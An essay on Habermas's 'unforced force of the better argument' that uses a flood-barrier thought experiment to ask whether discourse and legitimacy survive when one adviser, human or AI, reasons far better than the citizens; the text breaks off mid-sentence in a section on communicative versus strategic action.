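# Habermas's "Unforced Force of the Better Argument" Between Vastly Unequal Reasoners

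## Habermas on argument, agreement and legitimate rules

Jürgen Habermas thought that disputes should be settled only by the "unforced force of the better argument", by which he meant the influence of good reasons on people who remain free to reject them. Habermas (June 1929 – 14 March 2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist who wrote on the history of public debate, the philosophy of language, morality and law. In much of this work he argued that a rule is legitimate only if the people who live under it could agree to it in open argument.

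Habermas had this idea before he built a theory for it. In his first major book, published in 1962, he described the coffee houses and salons of early modern Europe as places where private people met to criticize their governments and, at least in principle, disregarded rank. Nearly all of them were educated men with property, as he later acknowledged. In the years after that book, he attacked two accounts of politics that give argument no role, both described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* entry. According to decisionism, reasoned persuasion cannot change people's values, so leaders simply choose among them or add them up. According to technocracy, the goals of growth, stability and security are fixed in advance, and a government earns legitimacy by following the experts who know how to reach them. Habermas complained that technocrats exclude the real questions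 from debate, namely which kind of growth to pursue, whose security to protect, and why.

To say what both accounts lacked, Habermas needed to explain how reasons can bind people together at all. He looked for the explanation in ordinary speech and set it out in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981).

### What a listener can accept or reject

A woman walking her dog sees a boy about to step onto a frozen pond and calls out that the ice is thin. On Habermas's account, she makes three "validity claims" at once. She claims that what she says is true, which the boy can contest by replying that he drilled a hole this morning and found fifteen centimetres of ice. She claims that it is right for her to address him like this, which he can contest by telling her that she is not his mother. And she claims to be sincere, which he can contest by saying that she only wants the pond for her dog.

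With each claim, the speaker implicitly guarantees that they could give good reasons for it if necessary. The listener is always free to say "yes" or "no". If the boy says yes, he and the speaker agree on all three levels at once. Habermas regarded this kind of agreement as the built-in goal of human speech.

Habermas's evidence for exactly three claims is that a listener can always reject an utterance on these three grounds. Dorschel replied that people also reject utterances for being too loud or badly put, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* entry concludes that the argument for exactly three begs the question. The triad is better treated as a starting assumption, though it still sorts most everyday objections well enough.

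Habermas also made a bolder claim about meaning. Philosophers of language had often held that understanding a sentence means knowing what would make it true. Michael Dummett, a British philosopher, objected that nobody could find out whether many sentences are true, although we know what would justify asserting them. He proposed that understanding a sentence means knowing when one would be entitled to assert it. Habermas extended this proposal from assertions to all speech, including promises, requests and warnings: "We understand a speech-act when we know what makes it acceptable." So the boy understands the warning if he knows what would back it up, such as a week of thaw or a crack near the bank, and what would entitle a stranger to shout at him.

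Joseph Heath, a Canadian philosopher, argued that Habermas's extension of Dummett's proposal fails. The proposal is part of an explanation of how we understand sentences we have never heard before by combining the meanings of their parts. The force of an utterance, such as whether it is a warning or a joke, has no parts that combine in this way. On Heath's view, perhaps only the claim to truth is part of the meaning of what people say. Habermas later treated truth as the model case of validity and moral rightness as merely analogous to it, but he never explained the basis for the analogy.

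Heath seems to have the stronger argument here. A person can understand the sentence "you ought to give a tenth of your income away" without knowing how anyone would justify it. So a listener may understand exactly what a rule requires of her and still be unable to say whether she should accept it. Even on Habermas's own formula, to understand the demand she needs to know only what kinds of reasons would support it, and she can know that without being able to find or check those reasons herself.

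### Seeking agreement and seeking success

The rest of Habermas's theory depends on a distinction between two ways of getting other people to cooperate. In communicative action, a speaker coordinates with others by seeking agreement based on reasons each side can accept or reject. In strategic action, a speaker influences others, openly or covertly, as a means to her own success. Habermas treated strategic action as the social version of instrumental action, in which a person picks the best available means to an end.

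He explained the difference with two terms from J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who first studied speech as a form of action. A speaker's illocutionary aim is for the listener to understand and accept what she is openly doing in speaking, such as asserting or promising. A perlocutionary effect is a further effect on the listener, such as alarm or compliance. In 1981 Habermas defined communicative action as speech in which all participants pursue only illocutionary aims. That definition was too strict, because the woman at the pond wants the boy to stay off the ice as well as to accept what she says about it.

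His later definition allows for this. Speakers act communicatively when they pursue their illocutionary aims "without reservation" and reach any further goal only through those aims. The woman meets this definition because she hopes to keep the boy safe by getting him to accept, for good reason, that the ice is thin. A man who says the same words, but knows that the ice is sound and wants the pond to himself, acts strategically and covertly, because his plan works only as long as the boy mistakes his words for an honest warning.

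Habermas inferred from cases like the lying man's that strategic uses of language could not exist without communicative ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think he failed to prove this. Critics also dispute other parts of his contrast between the two, including his assumption that strategic actors must be selfish, though several of those critics still accept the basic distinction.

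### From talk to discourse

Most of the time people say yes without noticing. When somebody says no, the speaker has to choose how to respond. The woman can walk on, threaten to fetch the boy's father, or give the boy her reasons and listen to his. If they exchange reasons and each tries to convince the other, they are engaged in what Habermas called discourse, a form of argument in which people use reasons to test a disputed validity claim. If the test succeeds, it restores the broken agreement or replaces it with a new one.

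Discourse in this sense has rules, which Habermas sorted into three levels. At the level of logic, speakers must not contradict themselves and must use their words consistently. At the level of procedure they may assert only what they believe, and must justify it on request or explain why they decline to. The remaining level protects the process itself against coercion, repression and inequality. For it Habermas borrowed a list from Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher:

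- Every person who is able to speak and act may take part.
- Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express his or her attitudes, desires and needs.
- No coercion, whether internal or external, may keep a speaker from exercising these rights.

Habermas offered the list as a sample and never published a complete one. He identified such rules by looking for self-defeating statements. "It is raining but I don't believe it" contains no logical contradiction, yet nobody can sincerely assert it, because asserting something commits the speaker to believing it. Similarly, a committee chair who said she had convinced everybody by locking the doubters out would be misusing the word "convinced". Karl-Otto Apel, a colleague of Habermas, hoped to use such statements to construct an ultimate proof of a minimal ethics. Habermas thought that they show which rules arguers rely on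 but do not by themselves justify those rules.

A later, four-item version of the list appears in Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*. Nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded; all participants must have an equal opportunity to contribute; they must mean what they say; and communication must be free of coercion, so that only the better reasons move anyone to a "yes" or a "no". Both versions grant rights and opportunities. Both also make some ability a condition of taking part, since Alexy's list admits anyone able to speak and act, and the 1998 list admits anyone who could make a relevant contribution. Neither explicitly requires participants to reason equally well, and the wording leaves open whether an equal opportunity to argue also requires an equal capacity to argue.

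No actual meeting satisfies all of this, as Habermas acknowledged. He described the rules as assumptions that people cannot help making when they argue in earnest, even where the facts contradict them. In an interview published in *Kommunikative Vernunft* (Krüger, Demmerling and Habermas, 2016), he compared them to voters' assumption that every vote counts. People would not vote without that assumption, and when experience keeps refuting it, they stay at home or turn to populists.

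### The origin of the phrase and what it excludes

The German phrase is *der zwanglose Zwang des besseren Arguments*, a deliberate near-contradiction, since *Zwang* means compulsion and *zwanglos* means free of it. It comes from Habermas's writings of the early 1970s, in which he tried to explain what truth is.

*Vorbereitende Bemerkungen zu einer Theorie der kommunikativen Kompetenz* (Habermas, 1971) is an essay on the competence of speakers, published in a volume of debate with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In it, Habermas rejected the view that a true statement is one that corresponds to reality, arguing that we can only say what "reality" is by making further statements. He proposed instead that a statement is true if everyone else could potentially assent to it. But people also agree on falsehoods, sometimes because they are frightened and sometimes because nobody present knows better.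 Habermas therefore needed a way to tell a true consensus from a false one without comparing either with the facts.

His solution was to look at how the consensus comes about. He imagined an "ideal speech situation," a discussion in which all participants have equal chances to use every type of speech act and nobody dominates anybody else. If people reach agreement there, only the quality of the arguments can have brought it about, and this influence is what he calls the "unforced force of the better argument."

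Habermas came to regret the label "ideal speech situation". In the interview with Krüger and colleagues, he called it misleading because it turns a set of assumptions into a thing. He also dated its first publication to 1972, which is slightly too late. *Eine Kritik der "Theorie der Kommunikativen Kompetenz"* (Zifonun, 1975) reviewed the two essays in the Luhmann volume of 1971 and discussed the ideal speech situation as part of their argument.

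Both essays met sharp criticism. In *Die realistischen Voraussetzungen der Konsenstheorie von J. Habermas* (1972), Beckermann objected that such a theory leaves arguments without a purpose. We normally give reasons as evidence that something is the case, but if the final consensus defines what is the case, it counts as true however people arrive at it, and the reasons no longer serve as evidence. Zifonun raised the practical objection that real conditions are never ideal, so anyone can dismiss any actual agreement as a false consensus, and asked who is to judge whether "all others" would assent.

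By 1998 Habermas had come to accept that a statement may be untrue however well people have justified it, so agreement under good conditions is a sign of truth but does not constitute it. He kept a closer connection between agreement and validity for norms. He held that there is no independent moral order for a norm to match, and that when people agree on a norm through discourse, their agreement itself helps to make it valid. On his view, then, someone who reasons far better than everyone else in a village can be right about the ice even if they all disagree with her, but she cannot settle in the same way what rules the village should live by.

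The "unforced force" excludes threats, violence, deception, pressure from rank, and the silencing or exclusion of people with something relevant to say. It also excludes bargains. Habermas distinguished an agreement that people reach because the same reasons convince them from a contract that each party signs for its own advantage. He measured an argument's strength by the soundness of its reasons, not by whether its conclusion follows necessarily from its premises. He took an argument's power to convince the participants as a sign of that soundness, though the sign can be no more reliable than the participants are.

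Some critics doubt that anything remains once all this is removed. Amy Allen, in *The Unforced Force of the Better Argument* (2012), objects that Habermas ends up with a form of reason purified of the strategic power relations that run through actual societies. Her objection is strongest against anyone who takes the phrase as a description of how parliaments or seminars work. If the phrase is read as a standard, it gives us a reason to look harder at the power relations Allen has in mind.

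### From discourse to legitimate rules

Two principles carry Habermas from the theory of argument to a theory of what makes rules binding. The discourse principle, which he labelled (D), reads in substance:

> Only those norms are valid to which all affected could agree as participants in rational discourse.

(D) gives a condition for validity but no method for checking it. For moral norms Habermas added a rule of argument, the universalization principle (U):

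> A norm is valid when all concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for each person's interests and values.

Suppose the village by the pond considers a rule that nobody may go onto the ice until a warden has tested it. Under (U), the villagers have to ask what would happen if everyone kept the rule, and consider the answer from the perspective of everyone affected, including the children who would lose mornings on the ice, their parents, the fisherman with forty years' experience of judging ice, and the warden who would have to get up early to test it. They must do this by talking to one another, because people understand themselves and their interests differently, and others may get those interests wrong. Habermas criticized Immanuel Kant, whose test of moral maxims inspired (U), for supposing that one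 person could carry out the test alone.

The word "could" makes this demand somewhat harder to maintain. All those affected by a norm may include distant strangers and people not yet born, and Habermas let the participants in a real discussion speak for those who are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that two people arguing on behalf of everyone hardly differ from one person reasoning on behalf of everyone. If that is correct, Habermas has conceded part of his case against the solitary reasoner, and a sufficiently good reasoner might claim to know what everyone would agree to without asking them.

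In 1983 Habermas proposed to derive (U) from two premises: the rules of discourse, which every arguer already accepts, and a modest idea of what it means to justify a norm. If the derivation worked, even a moral sceptic who entered an argument would be committed to considering everyone's interests equally. Neither Habermas's critics nor his followers think it works, with the possible exception of William Rehg. The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued that the derivation needs moral premises from the start, namely respect for every person and equal reciprocity between people.

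Habermas weakened his claims for (U) in stages. In the 1998 text he introduces it by abduction, as a plausible hypothesis. He still sketches a route to it from the presuppositions of argument, but he admits that it needs support from a theory of how modern societies develop. He also answers the charge that he had built morality into his premises. The duties to include others and to be truthful hold inside an argument, he says, and do not by themselves oblige anyone to do anything outside it. This answers the charge of circularity but creates another problem, because the less moral content the rules of argument have, the harder it is to see how a principle of equal concern could follow from them. The claim that a superior arguer owes her listeners equal consideration merely because she argues with them therefore needs another premise.

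The failure of the derivation does not undermine Habermas's account of legitimate law, because he based that account on (D), not (U). In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he combined (D) with the features of modern law to reach what he called the principle of democracy. Under this principle, a statute can claim legitimacy only if all citizens can assent to it in a lawmaking process that proceeds by discussion and itself has a legal basis. The reasons offered may concern morality, a community's values or what works in practice, and fair compromises are also allowed. However, legitimate laws may not contradict basic moral principles.

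In Habermas's account, most citizens never vote on a bill. They form opinions in the loose network of associations, newspapers and conversations that he called the informal public sphere, and those opinions reach parliament through elections and public pressure. When the process works, citizens receive reasons for the laws and can regard themselves as having made the rules they must obey. This process presupposes that the people who must say yes or no can assess the reasons they are given.

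Suppose one party reasons so much better than the others that they can't match her arguments or find the mistakes in them. Does real discourse become impossible, so that their agreement can no longer make a rule legitimate, or does their agreement still count if she explains herself in good faith?

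## Whether discourse requires equal reasoning power

Imagine a town of five thousand adults on a river that has flooded its lower streets twice in thirty years. The council wants to build a flood barrier. Every household would pay a few hundred euros a year for a generation, and in a high flood the barrier would push water onto the farms across the river. The residents will vote on it. Before they do, an adviser who reasons far better than any of them studies the question and sends every household ten pages explaining why the town should build the barrier. She believes what she writes, gains nothing from the outcome and will answer anyone's questions. A baker whose shop is on the lowest street reads the ten pages twice, finds nothing wrong with them and votes yes.

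The adviser could be a human expert or an AI system. We can treat her as a person for now, since whether a machine can make validity claims is a separate question. The first question is whether her exchange with the baker counts as discourse despite the gap in their reasoning power.

### What the adviser has that the baker lacks

The adviser knows more than the baker because she has studied a century of river records that he has never opened. She can narrow this gap by telling him what she found. She also reasons faster. If he raises an objection at a public meeting, she can reply immediately, and he may need a week to see what is wrong with her reply. The chairman can remove much of that advantage by adjourning the meeting for a month.

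Her advantage in searching for arguments is harder to remove. Suppose she considered several hundred arguments for and against the barrier and put the dozen best into her ten pages. The baker can check every step on those pages without knowing what she left out. An honest adviser includes the most serious objections she found, but the baker cannot confirm that she did. Opponents of the barrier could hire a second adviser to look for objections she omitted.

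She may also know the baker well enough to predict which paragraphs will win him over and which will lose him. Because this advantage comes from her knowledge of him rather than of the river, more records or time won't help him overcome it.

Finally, he may lack a concept that her case depends on. Engineers design barriers for a "hundred-year flood", which means a flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any given year, not one that comes once a century. The chance of at least one in thirty years is therefore 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. The baker can learn this in ten minutes. But if the adviser's best argument rests on an idea that would take him five years of mathematics to grasp, or that no human being could grasp, patiently explaining it at a public meeting won't be enough.

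A cognitive asymmetry is a difference in knowledge or reasoning power between two parties. It is extreme when the weaker party cannot judge the stronger party's arguments unaided. This can easily happen when the weaker party lacks a concept the arguments depend on, but rarely when the stronger party only reasons faster.

### The argument that discourse is impossible

Habermas did not argue that discourse across such a gap is impossible. The following argument is a reconstruction, which uses his terms and borrows some of its force from his critics:

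1. Discourse needs equals.
2. A listener's yes counts only if he can judge the reasons for it.
3. Across a vast gap he cannot judge them.
4. A speaker who can foresee his yes is producing it, and so acts strategically.
5. So his agreement legitimates nothing.

The list contains three separate arguments for the conclusion, and anyone defending the vote has to rebut all of them. If discourse requires equal reasoning power, the town's vote fails however well the baker understands the ten pages. If he cannot judge the reasons, his yes fails even if discourse among unequals is possible. If the adviser is steering him, his yes may fail even though he understands every line.

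The demand for equals is the most sweeping of these claims, because hardly any two people reason equally well. Taken strictly, it would disqualify almost every argument anyone has ever had. But it may mean something more modest. Discourse might need people who have equal rights to speak, question and object, who all have some minimum competence, or who are equally able to persuade one another. The town can easily grant equal rights, and most of its adults probably have the necessary competence, but the baker will never be as persuasive as the adviser.

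### What Habermas's conditions ask for

Habermas described the equality he had in mind most fully in "Wahrheitstheorien", a 1973 essay on theories of truth. The essay requires that everyone have an equal chance to use four kinds of speech act, which he had classified in lectures two years earlier. Barbara Fultner's introduction to the English edition of the lectures, Habermas (2001), describes them as communicative acts such as asking and replying, constative acts such as reporting and claiming, regulative acts such as ordering and requesting, and expressive acts that disclose a speaker's hopes or fears. A University of Groningen lecture slide, *Habermas' consensus theory of truth*, lists two of the conditions. All potential participants must have equal chances to take part, and all participants must have equal chances to offer interpretations and justifications. The other conditions require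 equal chances to express feelings and wishes, and to give and refuse orders.

The word "chance" makes these conditions ambiguous. An equal chance can mean equal odds of success, as in a lottery, or an equal opportunity to take part, as in an open audition. The baker has an equal opportunity to object, but he is much less likely to be right. Habermas's wording fits the second meaning better, since raising an objection is a speech act whether or not the objection succeeds. Fultner also reads him this way, summarizing him as saying that all speakers are "equally entitled" to make assertions, raise questions and objections, and justify their positions.

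Still, Habermas wanted these chances to ensure that only the quality of the arguments decided the outcome. Suppose page six of the adviser's case contains a doubtful assumption about rainfall. The assumption may go unchallenged because the chairman forbids questions about it, or because no resident notices it. Only the chairman's ban violates anyone's rights, but in both cases the town is left with an untested assumption. The 1973 conditions therefore grant equal entitlements but do not guarantee the result Habermas wanted from them.

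The entry rule that Habermas later borrowed from Alexy sets a threshold, "the competence to speak and act", and does not rank the people above it. The threshold includes more than the ability to talk. According to Fultner, Habermas assumed that speakers are accountable, meaning they can justify what they say and do. For moral questions he also drew on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, whose stages of moral development end, on Habermas's account, in the ability to see a rule from everyone else's perspective. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Habermas rightly says that his ethics makes very strong assumptions about people's capacity for moral dialogue, but none of those assumptions requires that people have it equally.

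When Habermas restated his later list of presuppositions in 2005, he ruled out self-deception as well as deception. The list still forbids excluding anyone "capable of making a relevant contribution". But if the adviser reasons so much better than the residents that none of them can improve her analysis, then perhaps none can make a relevant contribution, and the town could exclude them all without breaking the rule.

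This is less absurd than it sounds on a purely factual question. The older encyclopedia entry asks whether scientists can address a universal audience about things, such as subatomic particles, that only a few trained experts can investigate. But the decision about the barrier is not purely factual, because the town must also decide whether the farmers should take the water so that the shops stay dry. The answer depends on what people need and what they could live with, so the baker contributes something relevant when he describes what another flood, or another tax, would do to his business. When people are deciding on a norm, everyone it affects has something relevant to contribute.

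None of these texts requires people to be equally persuasive, and such a requirement would conflict with the idea of the better argument. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* attributes to Habermas and other deliberative democrats the view that speakers should have influence in proportion to the strength of their reasons. On that view, the adviser ought to have more influence than the baker if her reasons are better. A rule that made them equally persuasive regardless of their reasons would give his weak arguments as much force as her good ones.

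Part of Habermas's early work gives some support to the demand for equals. He took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that nobody can follow a rule entirely alone, because someone else must be able to check whether she is following it correctly. Using a word with a fixed meaning is a case of following a rule. As Fultner puts it, the idea presupposes that people have "the same competence" and can assess each other's performance. The baker and the adviser can check each other's use of "flood", "cost" and "fair". But if part of the adviser's case depends on a concept that no resident has, nobody in town can tell whether she is using it correctly, and the checking goes only one way. The demand for equals is most plausible here, but it applies only where the residents lack a concept, which affects only some of the ten pages.

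### Critics who want more than equal rights

Keane (1984), in *Elements of a Radical Theory of Public Life*, objects that Habermas assumes speakers are already competent. In Habermas's account, they already agree that they should cooperate to reach an understanding, can tell what they are saying from what they are doing in saying it, and share a tradition. Keane sides with John Dewey, the American pragmatist, who thought that a public of competent speakers did not yet exist. Keane grants that Habermas knew how long and risky the process of becoming competent is, but argues that he then analysed communication as if everybody had completed it.

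This is a serious objection to any theory that takes a minimum competence for granted. Some of the town's residents will be unable to follow ten pages of prose, let alone the statistics in them, and a rule that admits every competent speaker does not make these residents competent. Keane's remedy is political action and better institutions, but a public that had benefited from both could still include an adviser who reasoned far better than everyone else. He therefore gives us a reason to raise people to the threshold, but not to require that they be equal once they reach it.

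Keane also argues that Habermas separates rational speech too sharply from rhetoric. In his view, all speech persuades partly through its form. "Property is theft" works by joining two ideas that people had kept apart, which lets them see something new. If Keane is right, the ten pages may owe some of their success to phrasing that the baker never notices, and a better reasoner may well be better at phrasing too. But rhetoric can also help a weaker listener. The older encyclopedia entry describes how William Rehg supplemented Habermas with Aristotle's account of how speakers appeal to character and emotion. Rehg was interested in speech that helps an audience judge responsibly. A vivid description of water coming through the bakery door might help the baker judge responsibly, or it might stop him from thinking about the farms.

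The American political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson argue more directly for equal abilities. In a 1997 essay, they argued that deliberation requires equal opportunity of access to political influence. *Democracy and individual capacities* (2013), a blog post about their later book *The Priority of Democracy*, quotes them as saying that each citizen must "be able to advance arguments that others might find persuasive". They criticize the philosopher John Rawls for assuming that citizens have the necessary capacities and for accepting any differences above a minimum.

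The blog post defends Rawls on the ground that he counted self-respect among the goods a just society must distribute, and wanted education to help people take part in public affairs. A society that followed his principles would therefore probably give most adults the capacities that Knight and Johnson have in mind. This is a good answer for ordinary citizens, but it does not solve the baker's problem. Rawls did hold that political liberties must have a "fair value" in practice, but he meant that similarly gifted and motivated people should have similar chances of influence, whatever their social class. This principle does not cover the baker and the adviser, because they are not similarly gifted.

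Knight and Johnson's own sentence doesn't quite require equality either. The minimum is being able to make arguments that others might find persuasive, and the adviser can far exceed it without causing the baker to fall short. Jane Mansbridge made a similar point in 1980 about theorists who demanded an equal voice in politics for its educational benefits, when some voice might be enough to provide them.

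However, whether people find the baker's arguments persuasive depends partly on what else they hear. Before the adviser arrived, he could sometimes change his neighbours' minds about the river. Now she answers each of his points within seconds, and he persuades nobody. He has fallen below the minimum although his abilities have not changed. A large enough gap can thus put a competent citizen in the same position as someone who lacks schooling. This substantial support seems to be the most that a defender of the demand for equals can get from Knight and Johnson.

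The American philosopher James Bohman described a related condition, "political poverty", in which people cannot make effective use of their opportunities to influence public deliberation. They may vote and attend meetings, but they cannot get their concerns onto the agenda or get a proper reply, and others then take their silence for consent. Bohman's idea is useful because the baker can escape political poverty without winning the argument, if he can start a discussion about his concerns and get an answer that deals with them.

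Two other critics worried more about how people receive an argument than about who can produce one. Lynn Sanders, an American political scientist, pointed out in "Against Deliberation" (1997) that some people are listened to less than others, whatever they say. She cited research showing that men and people of higher status tended to talk more on American juries. She argued that deliberation needs mutual respect, which it cannot create by itself, and that a discussion that seems to be going well can hide the lack of it.

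The political philosopher Iris Marion Young blamed the rules of argument themselves. In a passage quoted in Evergreen State College's *Norms of deliberation as culturally specific*, she says that theorists who restrict democratic discussion to critical argument "assume a cultural bias". Formal and orderly speakers get credit that plainer speakers do not. She wanted discussion to include greeting, storytelling and rhetoric as well. Scudder (2015) counts Young among the "difference democrats" and contrasts her with Chantal Mouffe and William Connolly, who give up the deliberative ideal altogether. Scudder reports that critics of this kind have called rational argument "coercive and exclusive", a phrase taken from the political theorist John Dryzek.

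Sanders and Young are right about much of public life, but they mainly criticize unequal status. Suppose the adviser listens courteously to everyone, and the meeting gives a farmer's memories of the last flood as much attention as her graphs. The town would then have met most of Sanders and Young's demands, but the adviser would still reason far better than anyone else in the room, and she might also tell better stories.

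Defenders of Habermas answer all these critics by pointing out that his conditions are entitlements, and that he never claimed real discussions fulfil them. This reply has some basis in how democratic theorists use the word "equality", which Moscrop and Warren observe in *When is Deliberation Democratic?* almost always refers to citizens' rights and powers, such as equal votes. But they also ask for "equity" in processes and outcomes, and count both equality and equity as part of what makes deliberation democratic. The critics' demand therefore still needs an answer, even if defenders call it a demand for equity rather than equality.

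Participants in an argument also assume equality, even though the facts contradict them. Habermas long wrote as if real discussions had to come close to an ideal, in which case the legitimacy of a vote might shrink steadily as the gap between the speakers grew. In his later view, according to the older encyclopedia entry, people may regard a result as reasonable as long as they look hard at the process and find no obvious exclusion, suppressed arguments, manipulation or self-deception. Research showing that high-status jurors dominate the discussion does not refute Habermas, because it identifies the sort of problem that people applying his standard should look for.

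This answer works for equal rights but would not work for equal ability. Everyone in the town knows that the adviser outclasses them, so they could not sincerely assume otherwise. If they tried, they would be deceiving themselves, which the 2005 list rules out. But they can sincerely assume that anybody's objection deserves a reply on its merits, even if most objections will turn out to be mistaken. An assumption of equal rights is therefore far more plausible than one of equal ability among people who argue in earnest.

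### What the right to object is worth

Discourse therefore does not require participants to have equal reasoning power. But this may be little comfort to the baker, who has the same right to object as everyone else but loses the argument whenever he does.

A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster has the same right to move as she does, but it does him no good. The purpose of discourse, unlike that of chess, is to find out whether a claim holds up, so nothing has gone wrong if the barrier is a good idea and the baker fails to refute the case for it. The value of his right to object depends on which exchanges he loses. If he loses only when he is mistaken, his objections test the adviser's case very well. If he also loses when he has found a real mistake, they don't test it, and they may do harm by leading neighbours who watched her answer him to trust a faulty plan more than before.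 Sanders's warning about discussions that only seem to go well applies here even if everybody is polite.

Equal rights can achieve a lot even when abilities are unequal. Suppose that the ten pages contain a serious mistake, and that each resident has only a one in a thousand chance of spotting it. If all five thousand look for it independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Many weak critics can together catch a mistake that each would probably miss alone, provided that each of them may speak and somebody listens. In practice they would not be independent, because neighbours talk to each other and tend to overlook the same things. And if the mistake involves a concept that no resident has, none of them can find it, however many there are.

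Even if the baker finds the mistake, somebody has to pick out his sound objection from hundreds of unsound ones. The adviser is best able to do that. If she is honest, she will tell him that he is right and correct page six, but if she is dishonest, or too fond of her own plan, she can probably talk him out of his discovery. So the better she reasons than he does, the more the value of his right depends on her good faith.

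A rival adviser would make the testing of an argument less dependent on the baker. Habermas held that arguments gain their standing by surviving severe criticism, and the older encyclopedia entry treats this as a condition for calling them strong. The ablest critic taking part largely determines how severe the criticism is, and that need not be the baker. Two advisers who search each other's work for errors would test the case for the barrier much better than he could, but this would not help him understand it. He could not follow their exchange, and his reason for accepting the result would be that one of them had lost.

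The baker can also object in ways that don't require him to reason well. He can tell the adviser that her barrier would close the only street his customers can take to the shop, or that he would rather risk a flood than see the water go onto his cousin's fields. She may have known about the street and could perhaps have guessed about the cousin. But Habermas criticized Kant for letting one person work out what everybody could accept, and guessing other people's objections for them is much the same.

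Habermas's rules do not oblige the baker to agree once he has run out of replies. If they did, his right to object would work against him, since the adviser could extract agreement from anyone by winning the exchange. He may say that he can't find a mistake on page six but can't check the page either, and that clever people have argued for bad bridges before. These are reasons to withhold his agreement, though they concern the adviser and her case rather than the river. According to the older encyclopedia entry, Habermas's theory implies that for many moral rules the best we can hope for is a partial justification, which does not convince everybody but which nobody has conclusively defeated. A no vote from the baker because he cannot check the argument is compatible with that.

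He will probably be outvoted, and having a vote does not make up for having little influence on the discussion. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* cites the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who argued that when some groups go unheard in public discussion, collective decisions are less likely to advance their interests, even if their votes count equally. In the town, the farmers and the baker all have a vote, but the adviser has shaped what everybody else believes about the barrier before the vote.

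The right to object therefore retains some value for a person who usually loses. It is most useful when he raises something the adviser had not thought of, or when she is honest enough to admit he is right. Her ability to predict him also threatens its value, because she may have foreseen his objection about the street weeks ago and worded page seven so that it would never occur to him. Nobody would have silenced him or taken away his right to object, but he would have had no occasion to use it.

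## Sincere explanation by a speaker who can predict the listener

The adviser words page seven so that the baker never thinks of his objection. She has not lied to him or silenced him, but according to the argument that discourse is impossible, she is acting strategically, because a speaker who can foresee a listener's agreement is producing it. If that is correct, no explanation from someone who knows her listener well enough to foresee his agreement can count as discourse, however honest she is. Testing this claim requires a precise distinction between communicative and strategic action, and Habermas revised his more than once.

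### Where Habermas drew the line

In *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, Habermas (1998) describes a woman who tells a friend that she has given notice at her firm. He can recognize her illocutionary aim, that he should believe the news, just by understanding the sentence. If she also hopes for a perlocutionary effect, such as frightening him, he can learn that only from what he knows about her and the situation, since in other circumstances the same news would have relieved him.

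In 1981 Habermas added a condition from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. A speaker achieves an illocutionary aim only by letting the listener know it, but she has to conceal a perlocutionary aim to achieve it. Habermas mentions a man who tells a story late in the evening to delay a guest's departure, and a commander who orders an attack to send his own troops into a trap. Since every perlocutionary aim was covert on this view, he excluded them all from communicative action, which is why his first definition was so strict. He did leave some room for practical purposes, because he regarded a listener who heeds a warning as keeping a commitment he made when he accepted it.

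In 1986, partly in reply to the American sociologist Jeffrey Alexander, Habermas revised these terms. He still counted both the listener's understanding and the listener's acceptance as part of the illocutionary aim. He now called every further effect perlocutionary, whether or not the speaker hides it, but treated as strategic only those that "come about only if they are not declared" and those that a speaker achieves by deception. The words "without reservation" in his later definition exclude people with such a hidden strategy. This revision helps the adviser, because if every communicative speaker wants acceptance, wanting the baker's yes cannot by itself make her strategic.

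In a 1996 essay, Habermas adds a distinction between weak and strong communicative action. In the weak kind, the parties need only be truthful and get their facts right. Suppose a farmer across the river tells the council that he will sell his land if the town builds the barrier. The council can accept that he means it and plan accordingly, even if his reasons are good only for him. In the strong kind, speakers also claim that something is right by standards that bind both sides. If the farmer says the town is not entitled to put its floodwater on his fields, the council has to accept or reject reasons that would hold for everyone.

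The adviser tells the town what it should do, so her ten pages belong to the strong kind. That sets a high standard, because Habermas speaks of agreement in the strict sense only when the parties accept a claim for the same reasons. He is not entirely consistent about this, since in the same essay he allows a listener to accept an assertion because the listener believes the speaker's guarantee that she could justify it if necessary.

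Taken together, the later essays distinguish communicative from strategic action by how a speaker gets what she wants. She acts communicatively if she relies only on other people accepting claims they can criticize, and strategically if she uses speech to influence them in some other way, whether or not she hides this.

### Threats, manipulation and self-deception

Strategic speech can be open. A bank robber who points a revolver at the teller and shouts "Hands up!" hides nothing about what he wants. In Habermas's analysis, he makes a claim to power instead of claiming that his demand is justified. The council would be doing the same if it threatened to close the baker's street unless he voted for the barrier.

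*Systematically Distorted Communication* (Gross, 2010) uses Habermas's 1982 definitions to distinguish two forms of covert strategic action. In manipulation, a speaker deceives others into thinking that she is trying to reach an understanding with them, whereas in systematically distorted communication she deceives herself about this. An adviser who secretly owns shares in the construction firm manipulates the town. An adviser who has spent her career designing flood barriers may sincerely believe that she is weighing the evidence when she is defending her life's work.

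Gross illustrates self-deception with an episode recorded by Victor Klemperer, a German scholar of Jewish descent who survived the Nazi years in Dresden. On the run after the Allied firebombing of the city, Klemperer befriended a pharmacist who had a Lithuanian grandmother, opposed the war and resented Hitler's contempt for other nations. The pharmacist had always avoided Jews and knew none, yet after an air raid she told Klemperer that "it is a Jewish war after all".

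The episode doesn't fit the 1982 definition very well, since Habermas required the self-deceived speaker to be acting strategically, and the pharmacist had no plan to influence Klemperer. Gross can count her because he thinks such speakers have ceded control of what they say to governments or special interests. He makes the same point about American doctors whose prescribing reflects drug companies' promotions.

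His broader version is more useful here. An adviser might be sincere and still carry out somebody else's plan, for example if she learned everything she knows about floods from firms that build barriers. Her sincerity would rule out manipulation of the baker but not self-deception.

### Whether the distinction survives its critics

Plot (2009), in *Communicative Action's Democratic Deficit*, accuses Habermas of vilifying perlocution. Habermas's lists of perlocutionary effects include frightening, misleading and humiliating people, but speakers also encourage, console and give hope. Plot exaggerates when he says that Habermas always chooses manipulative examples, since the 1996 essay mentions news that delights the hearer. But Plot is right about the 1981 definition, under which a friend who offers consolation acts strategically. The 1986 revision mostly fixes this, because people can usually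 admit that they want to console someone.

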